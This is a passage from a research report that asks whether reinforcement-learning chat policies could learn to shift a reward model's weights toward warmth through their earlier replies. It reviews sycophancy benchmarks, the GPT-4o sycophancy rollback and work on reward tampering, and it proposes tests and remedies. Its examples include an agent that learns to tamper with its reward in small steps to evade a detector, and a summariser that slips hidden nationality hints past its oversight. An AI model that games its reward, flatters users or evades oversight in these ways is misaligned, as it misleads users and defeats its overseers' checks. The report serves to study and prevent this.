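| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

On 2 to 8 per cent of the questions in the factual columns, the model lacked the right answer from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own figures.

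Emotional appeals weakened the model's position on 44.3 per cent of the turns that used them, compared with 21.6 per cent for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. If graders respond to emotion as these models do, a policy that is good at agreeing would get more reward in emotional conversations. The judge in Tang and colleagues' study saw only the current turn, so the study doesn't show whether earlier turns affect a grader.

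*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the newest in these tests, in conversations of five user messages and five replies. A judge scored sycophancy separately from failure to acknowledge the user's feelings, so warmth alone didn't count against a model. Sycophancy rates ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4 per cent.

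In 94 per cent of the cited failures, the problem came after the first reply. Each simulated user follows a plan that adds arguments and pressure turn by turn, so most failures would probably come after the first reply even if models did nothing early on to make their own later agreement more likely.

A system prompt that told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy rate to 3.1 per cent, but raised the rate at which it failed to acknowledge feelings from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. A few lines at the start of a conversation can therefore greatly change how a current model balances accuracy and warmth. A judge built on such a model might change in the same way, but Pulipaka and colleagues did not test this because they kept their judge's instructions constant.

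In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) question whether a single score can describe how readily a model gives way. They replayed conversations to eleven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, once with a line of pushback and once with that line deleted. In their main comparison, on moral questions, GPT-5 Mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when that line was deleted. A mild challenge that offered no opinion added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite opinion added 13.1 points and the mild challenge added 21.7. Across ten of the models, susceptibility to stated opinions was almost unrelated to susceptibility to challenges.

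Adding a rationale to the assistant's own earlier answer made models more likely to stand by that answer when nobody objected, but it reduced the effect of a contrary opinion by only 3.1 points on average. An assistant's earlier words can therefore influence its later ones, but the experiment did not measure how a grader would score the resulting answers.

### Context without an opinion

Agreement can also increase when the earlier conversation has nothing to do with the question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 students to use a chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models these conversations as context and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, forum members had judged the person asking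 to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

Jain and colleagues also tried two other kinds of context. One was a short profile of the student, distilled from the conversations. The other was a set of machine-generated exchanges about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about any user. The changes in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points, were:

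| Model | Rate without context | Student's profile | Student's conversations | Unrelated exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 | not stated |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 | +5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change | +25 | +15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change | not stated |

The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of their effect. The unrelated exchanges are more interesting here because they raised agreement without giving the model a view to agree with. Temkit's judges also drifted after a series of earlier verdicts, even though no user had expressed an opinion.

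These exchanges included assistant replies, so the policy's earlier replies might have contributed. But Jain and colleagues did not vary the assistant's side separately from the user's, and they measured the advice, not a grader's reward for it. Llama's figures also exclude many contexts that made the model produce gibberish, including 55 per cent of the unrelated contexts.

### The GPT-4o update

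In April 2025, a change in reward weights made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. People at OpenAI had made the change, not the model itself. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began a full rollback the next day.

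OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains what went wrong in training. OpenAI rates replies with several reward signals, and their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory and used fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

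In terms of the weighted formula, the developers added a component that tends to favour agreement, and the older components lost influence. They did this before the policy wrote the replies that training would score, and nothing in the account suggests that those replies changed the reward weights. The episode is therefore good evidence that changing the reward weights can alter a deployed model's behaviour, but not that a policy can change those weights itself.

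Steering could still have contributed in principle. A user who gives a thumbs-up has read the whole conversation and may be rating partly by the mood that earlier replies created. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI admits that it relied too heavily on immediate feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Neither account makes clear whether training gave early replies credit for later ratings, which steering requires.

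The problem also got through OpenAI's checks before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. A policy that steered toward agreement would probably have passed the same checks, since people would have liked its replies too.

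### What would count as steering

Sycophancy would become steering if training made a model draw out a user's opinions or emotions more often because it could then score well by agreeing with them. For example, the assistant might start asking the dismissed employee to guess the notice period before giving the answer.

Whether asking for the user's guess raises the reward depends on the grader and the user. Under the constant weights in the opening example, the assistant can earn 0.70 by answering an employee who has no view. If the employee guesses wrongly, it can earn at most 0.60, by agreeing. If the employee guesses correctly, the right answer scores 0.9 on both components and earns 0.90. Assuming the question itself doesn't lower the reward at the first turn, asking therefore raises the average reward only if more than a third of employees guess correctly. If fewer do, training would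 teach the assistant to agree with wrong guesses but not to ask for them.

Suppose a stated guess also raises the weight on agreement from 0.5 to 0.7. Agreeing with a wrong guess then earns 0.72, so the model gets more reward by asking for a guess even if every employee guesses wrongly. The shift in weight accounts for 0.12 of that reward, and only this part counts as steering.

None of the sycophancy studies described here measures how often a model gets users to state their views, or whether training makes it do so more often. The user holds a false belief from the first message in Tang and colleagues' study and arrives with a plan in Pulipaka and colleagues'. The older benchmarks use scripts, and Shapira and colleagues start from conversations in which the user has already revealed a belief. Jain and colleagues used conversations in which people wrote freely, but they didn't count how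 often the chatbot had asked for an opinion, and they didn't train a model.

The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who simulated therapy conversations in which a policy needed an early exchange to identify which users would reward extreme agreement. But they did not report whether the policy learned to ask more questions.

A rise in questions asking for the user's view would not prove steering either. Tutors ask students to guess because it helps them learn, and career advisers need to know what their clients want. The rise would be more suspicious if it occurred when users asked factual questions, such as how long a notice period is, because their opinions have no bearing on the correct answer.

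## How to test for steering in a training run

No published experiment appears to have tested for steering directly. A direct test would train a policy against a gate that takes the policy's earlier replies as input, and record how the weights change as the policy learns. Several projects have run parts of such a test for other reasons.

CARE, the emotional-support system that Huang and colleagues built, comes closest. Its gate takes the policy's earlier replies as input and outputs the reward weights at every turn. Steering would show up in a comparison of the weights in conversations from early and late in the policy's training, but the published plots instead compare the weights from the gate before and after it learned from human preferences.

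CARE's training may not have rewarded steering anyway. One version builds on *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which rewards a whole conversation with the simulated user's final emotion score. The other builds on *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which mixes credit for the immediate reward with credit for the return. Both procedures can credit an early reply for what follows. But CARE compares six replies to the same history, and if each reply was rewarded only with its own score, changing the weights used in later turns brought no reward.

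One result counts slightly against steering toward warmth. On EQBench3, a test of emotional intelligence, all three judges rated both versions of CARE as less warm than the same procedures with their original rewards. A policy that had learned to keep conversations emotional would probably have been rated warmer.

Bo and colleagues trained versions of their emotional-support system with three sets of constant reward weights, and versions that looked one, two or three turns ahead. These comparisons are useful, but no version earned credit for moving later weights, because the system scores each reply with the weights in force before it. In their counselling training run, Baldo and colleagues did credit early replies with later scores, but their reward model produced a single number, so there were no weights to record.

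Weights can also change with the policy without responding to the conversation. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), the weight on a turn depends partly on how much safety scores vary across the policy's sampled conversations. *MetaRubric* moves weight between training stages toward criteria that the policy often fails. Steering would move weight the other way, so this shift could hide it, and a test should keep the gate constant throughout training.

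Huang and colleagues plan to release model checkpoints where licences allow, which would allow a small first test. Anyone could run the frozen gate over new conversations from three policies: the starting policy, the one trained with CARE, and the one trained with constant equal weights. If the CARE-trained policy's conversations drew more weight to that policy's best component than the others did, a full experiment would be worthwhile. The effect may be small. In two of the three published cases, the reply's average scores on the three kinds of empathy were within half a point of one another, so moving the weights would have gained little.

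This check and the tests below are original proposals, except where a source is named.

### Splitting a gain in reward

When reward rises, the policy may have written better replies, or the weights may have moved toward what it already did well. If w and r are the weights and component scores in one conversation, and w′ and r′ are those in another, the difference in reward splits exactly into two parts:

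w′·r′ − w·r = ½(w + w′)·(r′ − r) + ½(r + r′)·(w′ − w)

The dot means multiplying component by component and adding the results. The first part is the average weights times the change in scores, and the second is the average scores times the change in weights.

In the example, the second reply scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth after either the plain or the emotional opener, so the first part is zero. The emotional opener lowers the accuracy weight by 0.5 and raises the warmth weight by 0.5. The second part is therefore 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is the whole gain at turn 2.

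Usually both the weights and the scores change. The clarifying question discussed earlier moved the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the scores from 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.8. The reward rose by 0.18, with the change in scores contributing 0.225 and the change in weights −0.045. The weight change contributes −0.045 when valued at the average of the old and new answers' scores, but 0.03 at the new answer's scores alone, because the new weights would have lowered the old answer's reward. The average is convenient for tracking a run because it treats both conversations alike, but a claim of steering should rest on the new scores, since those are what training rewarded.

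Researchers should split the gain for each pair of conversations that start from the same user message, then average the results. Averaging the weights and scores separately first would lose the connection between them. For example, a policy might become more accurate mainly in conversations where accuracy has the most weight, which is a real improvement.

The scoring criteria also have to stay constant. CARE rewrites its criteria at every turn, so a component score can rise because the new criteria are easier. Huang and colleagues trained one policy with changing weights and six constant criteria, which would suit this calculation well. But that policy scored only 41.6 on SentientBench, compared with 91.4 for the full method.

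### Swapping the history

The split can show that the weights moved but not what moved them. To test whether the policy's own words were responsible, we can keep the final reply fixed and change what came before it:

1. Take a conversation from the trained policy and record the gate's weights and the final reply's score.
2. Rewrite the policy's earlier replies in a neutral style, keeping every fact, question and piece of advice.
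3. Score the same final reply after the neutral replies.
4. Do the same with conversations that the starting policy had with the same simulated users.

In the dismissed employee example, the rewritten opening would give the deadline for a claim but leave out the sentences about how frightening the situation must feel. If the second answer then loses reward because weight moves back to accuracy, the sympathy had been raising that answer's score. The fourth step is needed because almost any style will change a gate's output a little, but if the model is steering, the effect should grow during training.

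Rewriting the earlier replies in a neutral tone might change the weights simply because the wording is different, so the test needs a control that rephrases those replies without changing their tone. It also needs one version that keeps the user's original messages, to isolate the direct effect of the assistant's words on the grader, and another in which the simulated user responds to the neutral replies, to add the effect that passes through the user. In the second version, the final reply may no longer fit some of the new conversations.

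A related test keeps the conversation and reply the same and changes the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,000 health conversations in which a language model reversed the meaning of each scoring criterion. If the judge had followed the criteria, every verdict should have reversed, but verdicts reversed in only 16.8 per cent of pairs with replies from Gemma and 32.2 per cent of pairs with replies from Llama. So a judge's written criteria or weights may have little to do with how it scores. When a judge states its own weights, researchers should check them against its scores before treating a change in the weights as steering.

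### Scoring several replies at each history

If the grader produces only a total, one final reply can't separate a weight shift from a reward offset. Two replies with different strengths can, provided that there are two components and their weights sum to one:

| Final reply | After the plain opener | After the emotional opener, if weights shift | After the emotional opener, if the grader adds an offset |
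|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.9, warmth 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| Accuracy 0.5, warmth 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The warmer reply scores 0.78 under either explanation. The more accurate reply's score falls by 0.20 if the weights shift and rises by 0.20 if the grader adds an offset. With more components, the test needs at least as many replies as components, plus one more if the weights don't have to sum to one. The replies must also differ in enough ways to tell the components apart, and extra replies help average out noise.

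Some training methods already produce the necessary replies. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) describes training a search agent by sampling several second queries after each first query. The average result across these branches estimates the value of the first query, and comparing the branches with each other measures the quality of each second query. In a chat experiment, the same branching would provide several replies to each conversation history.

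The component scores must come from a source other than the grader's total. Separate judges for narrow qualities are safer than one overall judge. In *APM*, a test of how well models adapt to users' tastes in style, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. A judge of personalisation still rated its reply 1.78, against 0.81 for an ordinary reply. Judges of accuracy and warmth should also see only as much history as they need, or the emotional opening could change their scores too.

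### Three training runs

These measurements can detect a shift that helps the policy, but steering also requires that training reinforced the earlier reply because of the shift. Testing this takes at least three versions of the same training run:

- a live gate, with each reply credited for its own and later rewards
- frozen weights, with the same credit
- a live gate with myopic credit

All three should use the same starting policy, users, component judges and number of training steps. The policy should be clearly better at one component, for instance kind but unreliable on difficult questions about employment law. The main outcomes are how often the policy writes openings that move the weights, and how much reward those shifts bring. Different explanations predict different patterns in how common such openings become:

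| Explanation | Live gate, full credit | Frozen weights, full credit | Live gate, myopic credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | More common | No change | No change |
| A reward offset | More common | More common | No change |
| The openings help the policy write better later replies | More common | More common | No change |
| The openings score well immediately | More common | More common | More common |
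| Accidental drift | More common | Little change | More common |

Scoring several replies to each conversation history distinguishes a reward offset from better later replies. More than one explanation can be true at once, so the size of the differences between runs matters as well as their direction.

The choice of frozen weights matters because constant equal weights, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison, differ from live ones in their average emphasis as well as in their response to the policy. Using the weights that the gate computes from the user's first message reduces the difference in emphasis. Another run could reuse, turn by turn, the weights that the gate computed for the starting policy's conversations. This would keep the usual decline in the weight on validating feelings but prevent the new policy from influencing it.

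Zhang and colleagues compute the advantage as α times a term for the return plus β times a term for the immediate reward, where α and β sum to one. Setting α to 0 is a simple way to make the credit myopic. But their immediate term compares replies with different histories, so a reply could look better just because its conversation was scored generously. Comparing several replies to the same history avoids this problem.

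Myopic credit also removes the incentive for useful planning. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* calls treating each turn as a separate problem a naive adaptation of single-turn training. In Bo and colleagues' system, crediting a reply only with the change by the next turn lowered the average score from 79.09 to 75.43. The test therefore needs the run with frozen weights, which keeps the incentive to plan and removes only the reward for moving the weights.

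Reversing the gate in half of the live runs would make the test stronger. An emotional history would move weight toward accuracy in those runs and toward warmth in the others. A policy that is better at warmth should learn emotional openings where they move weight toward warmth and avoid them where they move it toward accuracy. An offset, or an immediate reward for sounding kind, would have the same effect in both halves. Spohn and colleagues similarly randomize which user traits go with which preferences. They prove that if positive and negative links are equally likely, a model that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero, however biased the judge is.

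The amount of computing required looks manageable. CARE's main training took 100 steps on eight H100 processors, with conversations of eight turns. Testing three versions with five random seeds each would take 15 runs of about that size, plus the runs with reversed gates.

### Measuring quality independently

The training reward can't show whether users are better off, because steering raises it by design. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a useful way to measure quality separately. Every 20 training steps, the policy answers a set of unfamiliar prompts, and the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the same replies. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is overfitting to the training judge.

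However, a second judge that reads the whole conversation may respond to the same emotional opening. For questions about notice pay, a better main measure is the share of amounts that match a known answer. Human raters who don't know which run produced a conversation can assess whether it helped the user. Where only model judges are practical, it is better to use several. Huang and colleagues' best policy succeeded in 72 per cent of SentientBench conversations according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 88 per cent according to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30 per cent according to GPT-5.5, although all three ranked it first.

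The experiment has to allow for weight changes that should happen. One way is to give some simulated users a hidden fact that should change the weights, such as a risk of self-harm, and leave it out for similar users. A policy that asks careful questions should raise the weight on safety only in the first group. If the weight rises equally in both groups, the gate is responding to the questions themselves.

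Bo and colleagues' simulator could help test for steering when the weights depend on the user's emotional needs, because it derives the proper weights from the simulated user's hidden mental state and can restore a saved state. Suppose a gate reading the transcript gives warmth a weight of 0.7, the user's hidden state warrants 0.5, and the starting policy's replies would have led to a state that warrants 0.3. Then 0.2 of the increase from 0.3 to 0.7 comes from misreading the user, which is a grader error, and 0.2 comes from changing the user. People who don't know which run they are looking at should judge whether that change was good.

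### What a null result would mean

If the live gate produces no more weight-shifting openings than the other two runs, the policy may have had no incentive to steer, or it may have failed to find a shift that raises its return. To tell these apart, researchers should first measure whether the starting policy's rare emotional openings raise its return. If they don't, a null result shows only that training had no successful steering to reinforce with this gate and this policy.

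The experiment also needs a case where steering should be easy to learn. Krueger and colleagues built simple tests for this reason. In one, a model predicts two numbers that each average zero, so a model that isn't steering should predict zero for both. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second makes the first perfectly predictable at the next step. A chat version could move all the reward weight to warmth whenever an earlier reply contained a common phrase such as "that sounds hard". If the policy still didn't learn to use the phrase, the experiment would be too weak to detect subtler steering.

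If the policy learned the phrase but did not steer an ordinary gate, that would be good evidence that steering was weak or absent under those conditions. It would not rule out steering by a more capable model, in longer conversations or with a more responsive gate. An average could also hide steering that affects only a few users. Williams and colleagues' policy learned to treat a vulnerable 2 per cent of users differently, so researchers should examine the results for each kind of user separately.

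## Ways to remove the incentive, and what they cost

The incentive to steer should disappear if any one of its five premises fails. A remedy can change the gate's input, which replies get credit for later turns, how unevenly the policy scores across components, or how often the policy writes replies that shift the weights. Nobody appears to have tried a remedy against steering, so the evidence comes from related problems. The application of that evidence to reward weights and the worked figures are original to this report.

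Making weight-shifting replies rarer is the weakest option because it leaves the reward for them in place. Penalties that evolve during training, filters and more varied simulated users can all suppress these replies, but they share this flaw. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, show how a policy can get around such measures. Their agent collected apples in a 3D game and could push the blocks that stored its reward. They trained a detector that flagged tampering in 98 per cent of episodes when tested on an agent that already tampered. But a new agent, penalised for setting off the detector, learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, compared with 78 per cent for an agent trained without the detector.

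### Controlling what the gate reads

The simplest remedy is to compute the reward weights from the user's first message, before the policy has written anything, and freeze them. In the two-turn example, this made the plain opener the better choice. The policy can still increase its reward by influencing the user, for example by putting people in a mood where any reply seems kind.

Frozen weights also can't adjust to what the user discloses later, such as an overdose mentioned three turns after a question about medicine doses. Suppose the gate fixed the weights at 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. A reply that urges the user to call an ambulance scores 1.0 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, while one that only answers the latest question scores 0.1 and 0.9. Under the frozen weights, the totals are 0.55 and 0.82, so training reinforces ignoring the overdose. If a live gate had raised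 the safety weight to 0.7 and lowered the helpfulness weight to 0.3, the totals would have been 0.85 and 0.34.

A gate that reads only the user's messages would detect the overdose, and it would be unaffected if the assistant announced that brevity matters most or used the word "suicide" in a question. But the policy still influences what the user writes, so this gate would respond to the emotional tone that the dismissed employee picked up from the assistant. It also loses context. If the assistant asks about thoughts of self-harm and the user replies "yes, last night", the user's words alone give the gate almost no information.

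Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use a reward that leaves out the assistant's earlier replies. They wanted to stop models from building on their earlier mistakes, which accounted for more than 70 per cent of the multi-turn errors they examined. They merge everything the user has said into one complete request, then measure how likely the original model is to answer it with the new reply. This works well for their tasks, where the user's messages are pieces of a prepared problem and the assistant has little chance to change them. In open conversation, the merged request would include anything the assistant had led the user to say.

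A compromise is to freeze the weights, except that the safety weight can rise but never fall, and the others shrink in proportion when it rises. The grader would then respond to the overdose, but the policy would have a new incentive to raise false alarms early. For the user who slept badly, the higher safety weight added 0.175 to the next reply's reward, and under this rule it would add that much on every later turn. One false alarm at the start of a ten-turn conversation would add it nine times, so training could reinforce needless questions about suicide. A policy that scores lower on safety than on other qualities would have the opposite and worse incentive, to keep users from mentioning danger at all.

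Both incentives arise because the higher weight changes the reward for the rest of the conversation. Developers could avoid this by using the higher weight only to compare replies to the same history. A disclosure would then change which reply scores highest, but an earlier reply would get no extra reward for prompting it.

### Comparing replies to the same history

The same approach works for all the weights, not just the safety weight. The policy writes several replies to the same history, and training credits each reply only for how its immediate score compares with the others. The gate can keep setting the weights from the conversation because the same weights apply to every reply being compared.

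Chen and colleagues train their model this way. They collect conversation histories in advance, have the model write a group of final replies to each, and update it only on those replies. The method outperformed standard fine-tuning, and the improvement carried over from mathematics to programming. It need not take more computing than training on complete conversations. Writing six replies at each of eight turns produces 48 replies, as many as six complete eight-turn conversations, and requires fewer messages from the simulated user.

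The comparison must use only the immediate score. If it uses finished conversations, as REFUEL does, early replies can again earn more reward by influencing later weights. The remedy also fails if the grader sets its weights after reading the reply.

The main drawback is that useful planning is not rewarded. A question about when the dismissed employee started work may look weaker than an immediate answer, even if the model needs that date to answer correctly.

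### Myopic training with a forecast

MONA, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested on the model that wrote its own tests, tries to keep the incentive to plan. It trains the policy to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r_MONA(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds the actual rewards from later actions.

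Suppose the plain opener gets an immediate reward of 0.70, the emotional one 0.60, and the question about the employee's start date 0.50. An overseer who sees that the date will help adds 0.30 for the question and nothing for the others. The question then has the highest total, 0.80, and the emotional opener has the lowest.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper describes what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning what it could set directly to get more reward. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state and reward and all later ones, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. In the causal diagram used for the proof, an incentive to control something requires a path from the action, through that thing, to the reward being maximised, and MONA's objective contains no later rewards for such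 a path to reach. In a conversation, the weights on the next reply belong to a later state, so the policy has no incentive to move them. The theorem covers only incentives, so the policy could still have picked up a habit of moving the weights, from earlier training or by accident.

The theorem also depends on where the approval comes from. If the overseer forecasts the grader's later scores instead of the benefit to the user, they would add 0.20 for the emotional opener, because the next reply would score 0.78 instead of 0.58. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar failure in an experiment on loan decisions. A model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide on the loan. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. When the approval for a summary was the score of a frozen model's decision based on it, the summariser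 learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

They therefore recommend that the overseer judge whether a plan looks good, without observing its outcome. A skilled forecaster can undermine this even without observing the outcome. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden hints and forecast a high score without revealing why. Jiang and colleagues' reward model would be a poor source of approval for the same reason, since it learns to predict the return from a history and a reply.

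MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, since agreeing with a mistaken user earns reward immediately. The policy also has an incentive to influence the overseer, because the overseer's approval is part of its reward. An opener that sounds attentive might get a generous forecast even if it doesn't help. The overseer can look for these problems in one reply, which it can't do for steering.

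The policy may also lose good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion partly through a move that top players at first took for a blunder, and an overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems and preferred more monitoring, partly because of this loss. The loss is probably smaller in conversation, where people can usually see why a question or an explanation might help.

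A learned overseer may be harder to build than the original results suggest. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval scores in the camera experiment with two classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the job as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with exact approval. That version trained for about 1,500 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, so it may have needed more training, and the pilot shows little about whether a learned overseer would be good enough.

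Developers can also compromise by crediting each action with real rewards for a few steps and using approval after that. This wouldn't help against steering, because the emotional opener raises the reward on the next turn.

Short horizons can even encourage some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon learns to avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations. With MONA, the forecast has to include such delayed harms, and it will omit any the overseer doesn't foresee.

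### Putting components on a common scale

Shifting weight pays only if the policy scores higher on one component than on another. Developers can remove this difference by subtracting from each component the policy's own average score at that history:

centred score = score − average score of the policy's replies to the same history

The policy's average reply then scores zero on every criterion, so the policy gains nothing from a shift in weights. In the two-turn example, if the policy averages 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth at turn 2, both averages become zero. The emotional opener gains nothing at turn 2 and keeps its lower score at turn 1.

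But the average reply also scores zero after an excellent clarifying question. Later rewards average zero whatever happened before, so an early reply gets no credit for improving later ones. Centring rewards at every history therefore has the same effect as myopic training, including the loss of planning.

Subtracting fixed averages instead, such as those of the starting policy, would still reward improvements, but the incentive to steer the weights returns as the policy learns. Suppose the starting averages are 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth, and a clarifying question leads to an answer that scores 0.9 and 0.8. The adjusted scores are 0.4 and −0.1. Moving the weights from 0.5 each to 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on warmth now adds 0.15 to the reward, compared with 0.03 on the original scale. Developers would have to keep updating the averages, and the more closely the averages tracked the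 policy, the more credit for planning they would remove.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) centres and rescales each reward component, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation, before adding the components together. GRPO adds them first, which can erase differences between replies. Suppose a group has two replies, and one fails both of two yes-or-no tests. GRPO gives the other reply an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both, while GDPO gives it 1.41 for passing both. GDPO improved training on tool use, mathematics and programming, but none of these experiments tested steering. To block steering, the replies in a group would also have to share a conversation history, not just an opening message.

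Dividing by the standard deviation discards information about how much replies differ. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.80 for warmth, and another scores 0.5 and 0.82. With equal weights, the accurate reply wins by 0.85 to 0.66. After rescaling, each reply leads by the same amount on one component, so they tie. Centring alone preserves the 0.19 gap between them and is enough to remove the average gain from shifting weights.

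Changing the scale also doesn't stop reward components from competing. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting objectives can interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues themselves found that a model often optimizes an easy component whatever its weight. They recommend counting the easy component only when the harder one reaches a threshold.

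In the two-turn example, the reward could count warmth only if accuracy reaches 0.6. The second reply, at 0.5, would then earn 0.40 after the plain opener and 0.15 after the emotional one, so shifting weight toward warmth would reduce the reward. But once accuracy reached 0.6, the totals would be 0.66 and 0.81, and the incentive would return. Another drawback is that a kind reply to a grieving user would get no credit for its kindness if one factual error pulled its accuracy below 0.6.

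### Scoring the future by today's weights

Everitt and colleagues analyse an older idea, current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to 2007 work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the agent judges all future states by the reward function it has now. For a gated grader, the credit for a reply at turn t changes as follows:

Ordinary credit = w(hₜ)·rₜ + w(hₜ₊₁)·rₜ₊₁ + w(hₜ₊₂)·rₜ₊₂ + …

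Current-weight credit = w(hₜ)·rₜ + w(hₜ)·rₜ₊₁ + w(hₜ)·rₜ₊₂ + …

A reply no longer gains reward by shifting later weights, but it still gets credit for making later replies better. The gate can also keep responding to the conversation, which it can't do if the weights are frozen. If a user mentions an overdose at turn 4, the reply at turn 4 gets credit under the new weights, while the reply at turn 3 still gets credit under the old ones. Bo and colleagues' emotional-support system scores replies in a similar way over the few turns it simulates.

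The drawback is that the old weights can undervalue what a good question uncovers. When the user who slept badly disclosed thoughts of suicide, the weight on safety rose. The assistant's next reply would score 0.845 under the new weights but 0.67 under the old ones. If ordinary advice about sleep would have earned 0.80, current-weight credit discourages asking the question.

Scoring later replies by the old weights can also reward a policy for keeping the weights where they are. If the weights change, later replies will tend to suit the new weights and so score worse by the old ones. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have toward its reward function is to preserve it. That incentive disappears, as it does in their grid world, if the agent plans as though its present weights will always guide it. For a chat policy, this would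 require simulating later replies that still follow the old weights, because real conversations don't provide them.

Both results assume that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. This is true of a separate gate that the user never sees, but not of a simulated user who also grades the assistant, because the mood that determines the user's ratings also affects what they write next.

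### Grading a reply that nobody received

Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval for cases where a reply can influence its grader before being graded. The policy chooses two actions independently in the same situation. It takes one and asks for approval of the other, and the update uses only the approval. In a chat, the user would receive one reply while the overseer graded another. A flattering reply might make the overseer more generous, but any higher grade would go to the other reply.

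If the reply that was sent adds an amount c to whatever grade comes next, the average effect on the update is

E[c × ∇log π(k | h)] = E[c] × E[∇log π(k | h)] = 0

where k is the graded reply. The average splits into two factors because the replies are independent, and the second factor is always zero. Uesato and colleagues prove their guarantee only for additions like c, which don't depend on the graded reply. In other words, it covers a reward offset but not a weight shift.

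A shift of δ from accuracy to warmth adds δ × (warmth − accuracy) to the grade, which favours warm replies. By the same algebra, the policy trains as if the grader always used the average of the shifted weights. No reply gets a higher grade from the particular shift it causes, but warm replies become more common. If warm replies also shift the weights, the average moves further toward warmth as training continues.

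In the apple-collecting game, decoupled approval reduced tampering mostly because it is also myopic. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. Myopic training on approval reduced this to 18 per cent, and adding decoupling reduced it to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent trained on feedback it couldn't alter. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so human approval would probably work less well. Human overseers would also have to imagine how a user would react to a reply that was never sent.

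### Leaving the weights out of the credit

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise several of these ideas in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent gets credit for its effects on reward, except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate this credit, they set the delicate part to the value it would have had after some default action.

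If we treat the reward weights as delicate, we credit a reply with the sum of later component scores, each multiplied by the weight it would have had after an ordinary reply. The earlier clarifying question would keep full credit for improving the answer and lose only the 0.03 that came from the shift in weights.

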